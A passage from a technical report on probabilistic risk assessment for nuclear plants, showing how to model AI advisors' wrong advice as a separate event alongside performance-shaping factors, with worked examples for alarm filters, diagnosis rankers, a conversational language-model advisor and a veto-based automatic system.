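"Small" could mean less than a tenth of h_r, though a looser cut-off is defensible because the NRC regards a factor of 10 to 100 between the lower and upper bounds of an HEP as typical. The choice doesn't affect the running example. The extra failures there come to 0.003, three times the h_r of 0.001, so the wrong advice has to be an explicit event.

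With an h_w of 0.3, w would have to be below about 0.00033 to meet the first condition. To show this by the 3/n rule, a supplier would need about 9,000 simulated accidents of the relevant kind without an error. If nobody has measured h_w and the analyst sets it to 1, the limit on w is 0.0001 and the supplier would need about 30,000 simulated accidents.

The second condition matters even for an advisor this good. If w is 0.0003, wrong advice adds only 9% to the HEP of a single action. But if two actions rely on the advice, the event model gives a joint probability of 2.8 in 100,000, which is 24 times the product of the averaged HEPs. The NRC's suggested floor would raise that product to 1 in 100,000, which is still about three times too low.

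For a pair of actions, the comparison is between w·h_w² and h_r². To keep w·h_w² below a tenth of h_r², w would have to be about one in a million, the failure rate that Bye associates with nuclear process control. An advisor can be useful with a higher failure rate, but an analyst can average its errors into two independent HEPs only if w is that low.

Setting h_w to 1 works less well as a permanent solution. In the two-action example, it puts the probability of failing both at about 1 in 100, 11 times the probability when h_w is 0.3. The NRC warns that cautious values left in a model can make the wrong human actions and equipment failures look important, and a plant might then spend its training time on the wrong problem.

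Cautious values are still useful in a first pass, where the NRC recommends a probability of at least 0.1 for a single human failure event after the accident begins and at least 0.05 for several together in the same sequence. These values make the software less likely to discard a double failure before anyone has checked whether the two actions share an advisor.

The rule uses the w for the accident sequence being analyzed, so an advisor can pass in one sequence and fail in another.

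### Wrong advice as an event, working conditions on each branch

When an advisor fails the screen, the practical arrangement is to model wrong advice as an event and still use PSFs to adjust the HEP on each branch, because display quality, explanations and training affect how crews handle both right and wrong advice.

SPAR-H's multipliers can illustrate this, although nobody chose them with AI in mind. For an advisor with a w of 0.01 and a good interface, the diagnosis HEP is 0.005 when the advice is right, and the total with action errors is 0.006. If the display shows only the name of a generator, the analyst rates the wrong-advice branch as "misleading," and the total for that branch is 0.501. If the display also shows the level readings, so a crew can see the conflict, the analyst rates the branch as "poor," and the total is 0.101.

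| Design | Right advice | Wrong advice | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | — | — | 0.0110 |
| Name only | 0.006 | 0.501 | 0.0110 |
| Name with level readings | 0.006 | 0.101 | 0.0070 |

With a single interface rating, both designs would probably count as "good" and get 0.006. With a separate branch for wrong advice, the first design has no benefit and the second reduces failures by more than a third.

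The danger in combining the two approaches is counting the advisor twice. Each claim about it should go into one place:

| Claim about the advisor | Where it belongs | Where the analyst should not count it again |
|---|---|---|
| It is accurate | w | The interface rating |
| It detects failed sensors and withholds its answer | w, plus the probability of missing advice | The rating for reliable information |
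| Its display is clear | The interface PSF, on each branch | The complexity rating |
| Its right answers save time | The time PSF when the advice is right | The wrong-advice branch |
| Crews have practised with wrong advice | The training PSF when the advice is wrong | The interface rating |
| A second operator checks the diagnosis | Recovery, with a separate value on each branch | Any h_r or h_w measured with that operator present |

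Measured values need the most care because the failure rate from a simulator trial already includes the effects of any wrong advice. Suppose crews in a large trial received both right and wrong advice from the advisor and failed at an average rate of 0.00399. If the analyst uses this rate as h_r and then adds a wrong-advice branch, the calculation counts wrong advice twice and the HEP becomes 0.0070, about 74% too high. The correct h_r comes only from the trials with right advice.

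The opposite mistake is to count recovery twice. If experimenters counted a failure only when a misled crew had still not isolated the generator at the deadline, their h_w of 0.3 already allows for crews who changed their minds. Multiplying h_w by 0.1 for recovery would cut the HEP to 0.0013, a third of the right value. The analyst therefore has to define h_w by the same deadline as the human failure event in the PRA. In the loss-of-feedwater scenario, seven of ten crews missed one deadline, but all seven met the later one.

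If h_w does not include recovery, the analyst can credit recovery separately under the NRC's usual conditions, which include a clear cue that arrives in time, enough staff, a procedure and training. When the advice is wrong, the cue must also reach the crew without passing through the advisor.

### The rule applied to four advisors

**An alarm filter's** equivalent of wrong advice is burying the alarm that matters. Suppose a filter with fixed rules does this in 1 of 10,000 ruptures, the crew then fails 30% of the time, and h_r is 0.005. Burying the alarm adds 0.00003 to the failure probability, which is under 1% of h_r. If two actions depend on the same alarm, multiplying their average failure probabilities understates the probability that both fail by only about a quarter. A PSF is enough here, especially if the crew can still see the full list. Bye raises the possibility of a language model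 filtering alarms, and nobody should assume a w of 0.0001 for one. At a w of 0.01, the added failure probability is 59% of h_r, and the filter needs its own event.

**A diagnosis ranker** is a more realistic version of the running example. In the invented test results given earlier, its w is 0.022 for tube ruptures and 0.35 when the radiation monitor has failed. For ruptures in general, wrong advice adds 0.0066 to an h_r of 0.001. The crew also uses the diagnosis for several actions, so the ranker fails both conditions. The analyst should link the wrong-advice event to the monitor's failure in the fault tree and model a list that ranks the right accident second as a separate state.

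A conversational language-model advisor needs more branches because the crew can challenge it. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, it withdraws correct advice 5% of the time when challenged and wrong advice 80% of the time, and that crews fail 5% of the time after it withdraws its advice. If crews challenged every diagnosis, the advisor would withdraw correct advice in about 5% of accidents, five times as often as it initially gave wrong advice. The HEP would be 0.0044, slightly worse than the 0.0040 for crews who never challenge it. Crews who challenge it only when a gauge disagrees should do better.

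Tests of this advisor's w need to describe each accident in several wordings, preferably written by operators. Until someone runs such tests, the only defensible entry is the upper limit, calculated with a cautious value of w. If w could be as high as 0.05, the limit is 0.051, five times the unaided HEP, so a plant could not claim that the advisor reduces risk.

A system whose recommendation runs unless someone vetoes it is no longer an advisor in the sense used so far, because it acts on the plant. If the crew does nothing, the system isolates the generator it recommended, even if that generator is healthy. Suppose w is 0.01, crews veto half of the wrong recommendations, and once in 10,000 accidents they block a right one by mistake and then fail to isolate the generator. The HEP is then 0.0051, compared with 0.0040 for the ordinary advisor, even though failures after right advice have fallen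 tenfold.

That calculation uses a favorable estimate of how well the veto works. Skogstad and colleagues warn that analysts can easily be too optimistic about people who almost never act but must take control when something goes wrong. Bye asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight. A crew that has not worked out which generator is leaking has little reason to press the button. Until trials with operators in this supervisory role show that they catch errors in the time allowed, the analyst should set h_w to 1. The analysis then assumes that the crew catches none of the software's errors, so the right comparison is with the strict reliability figures for automatic equipment.
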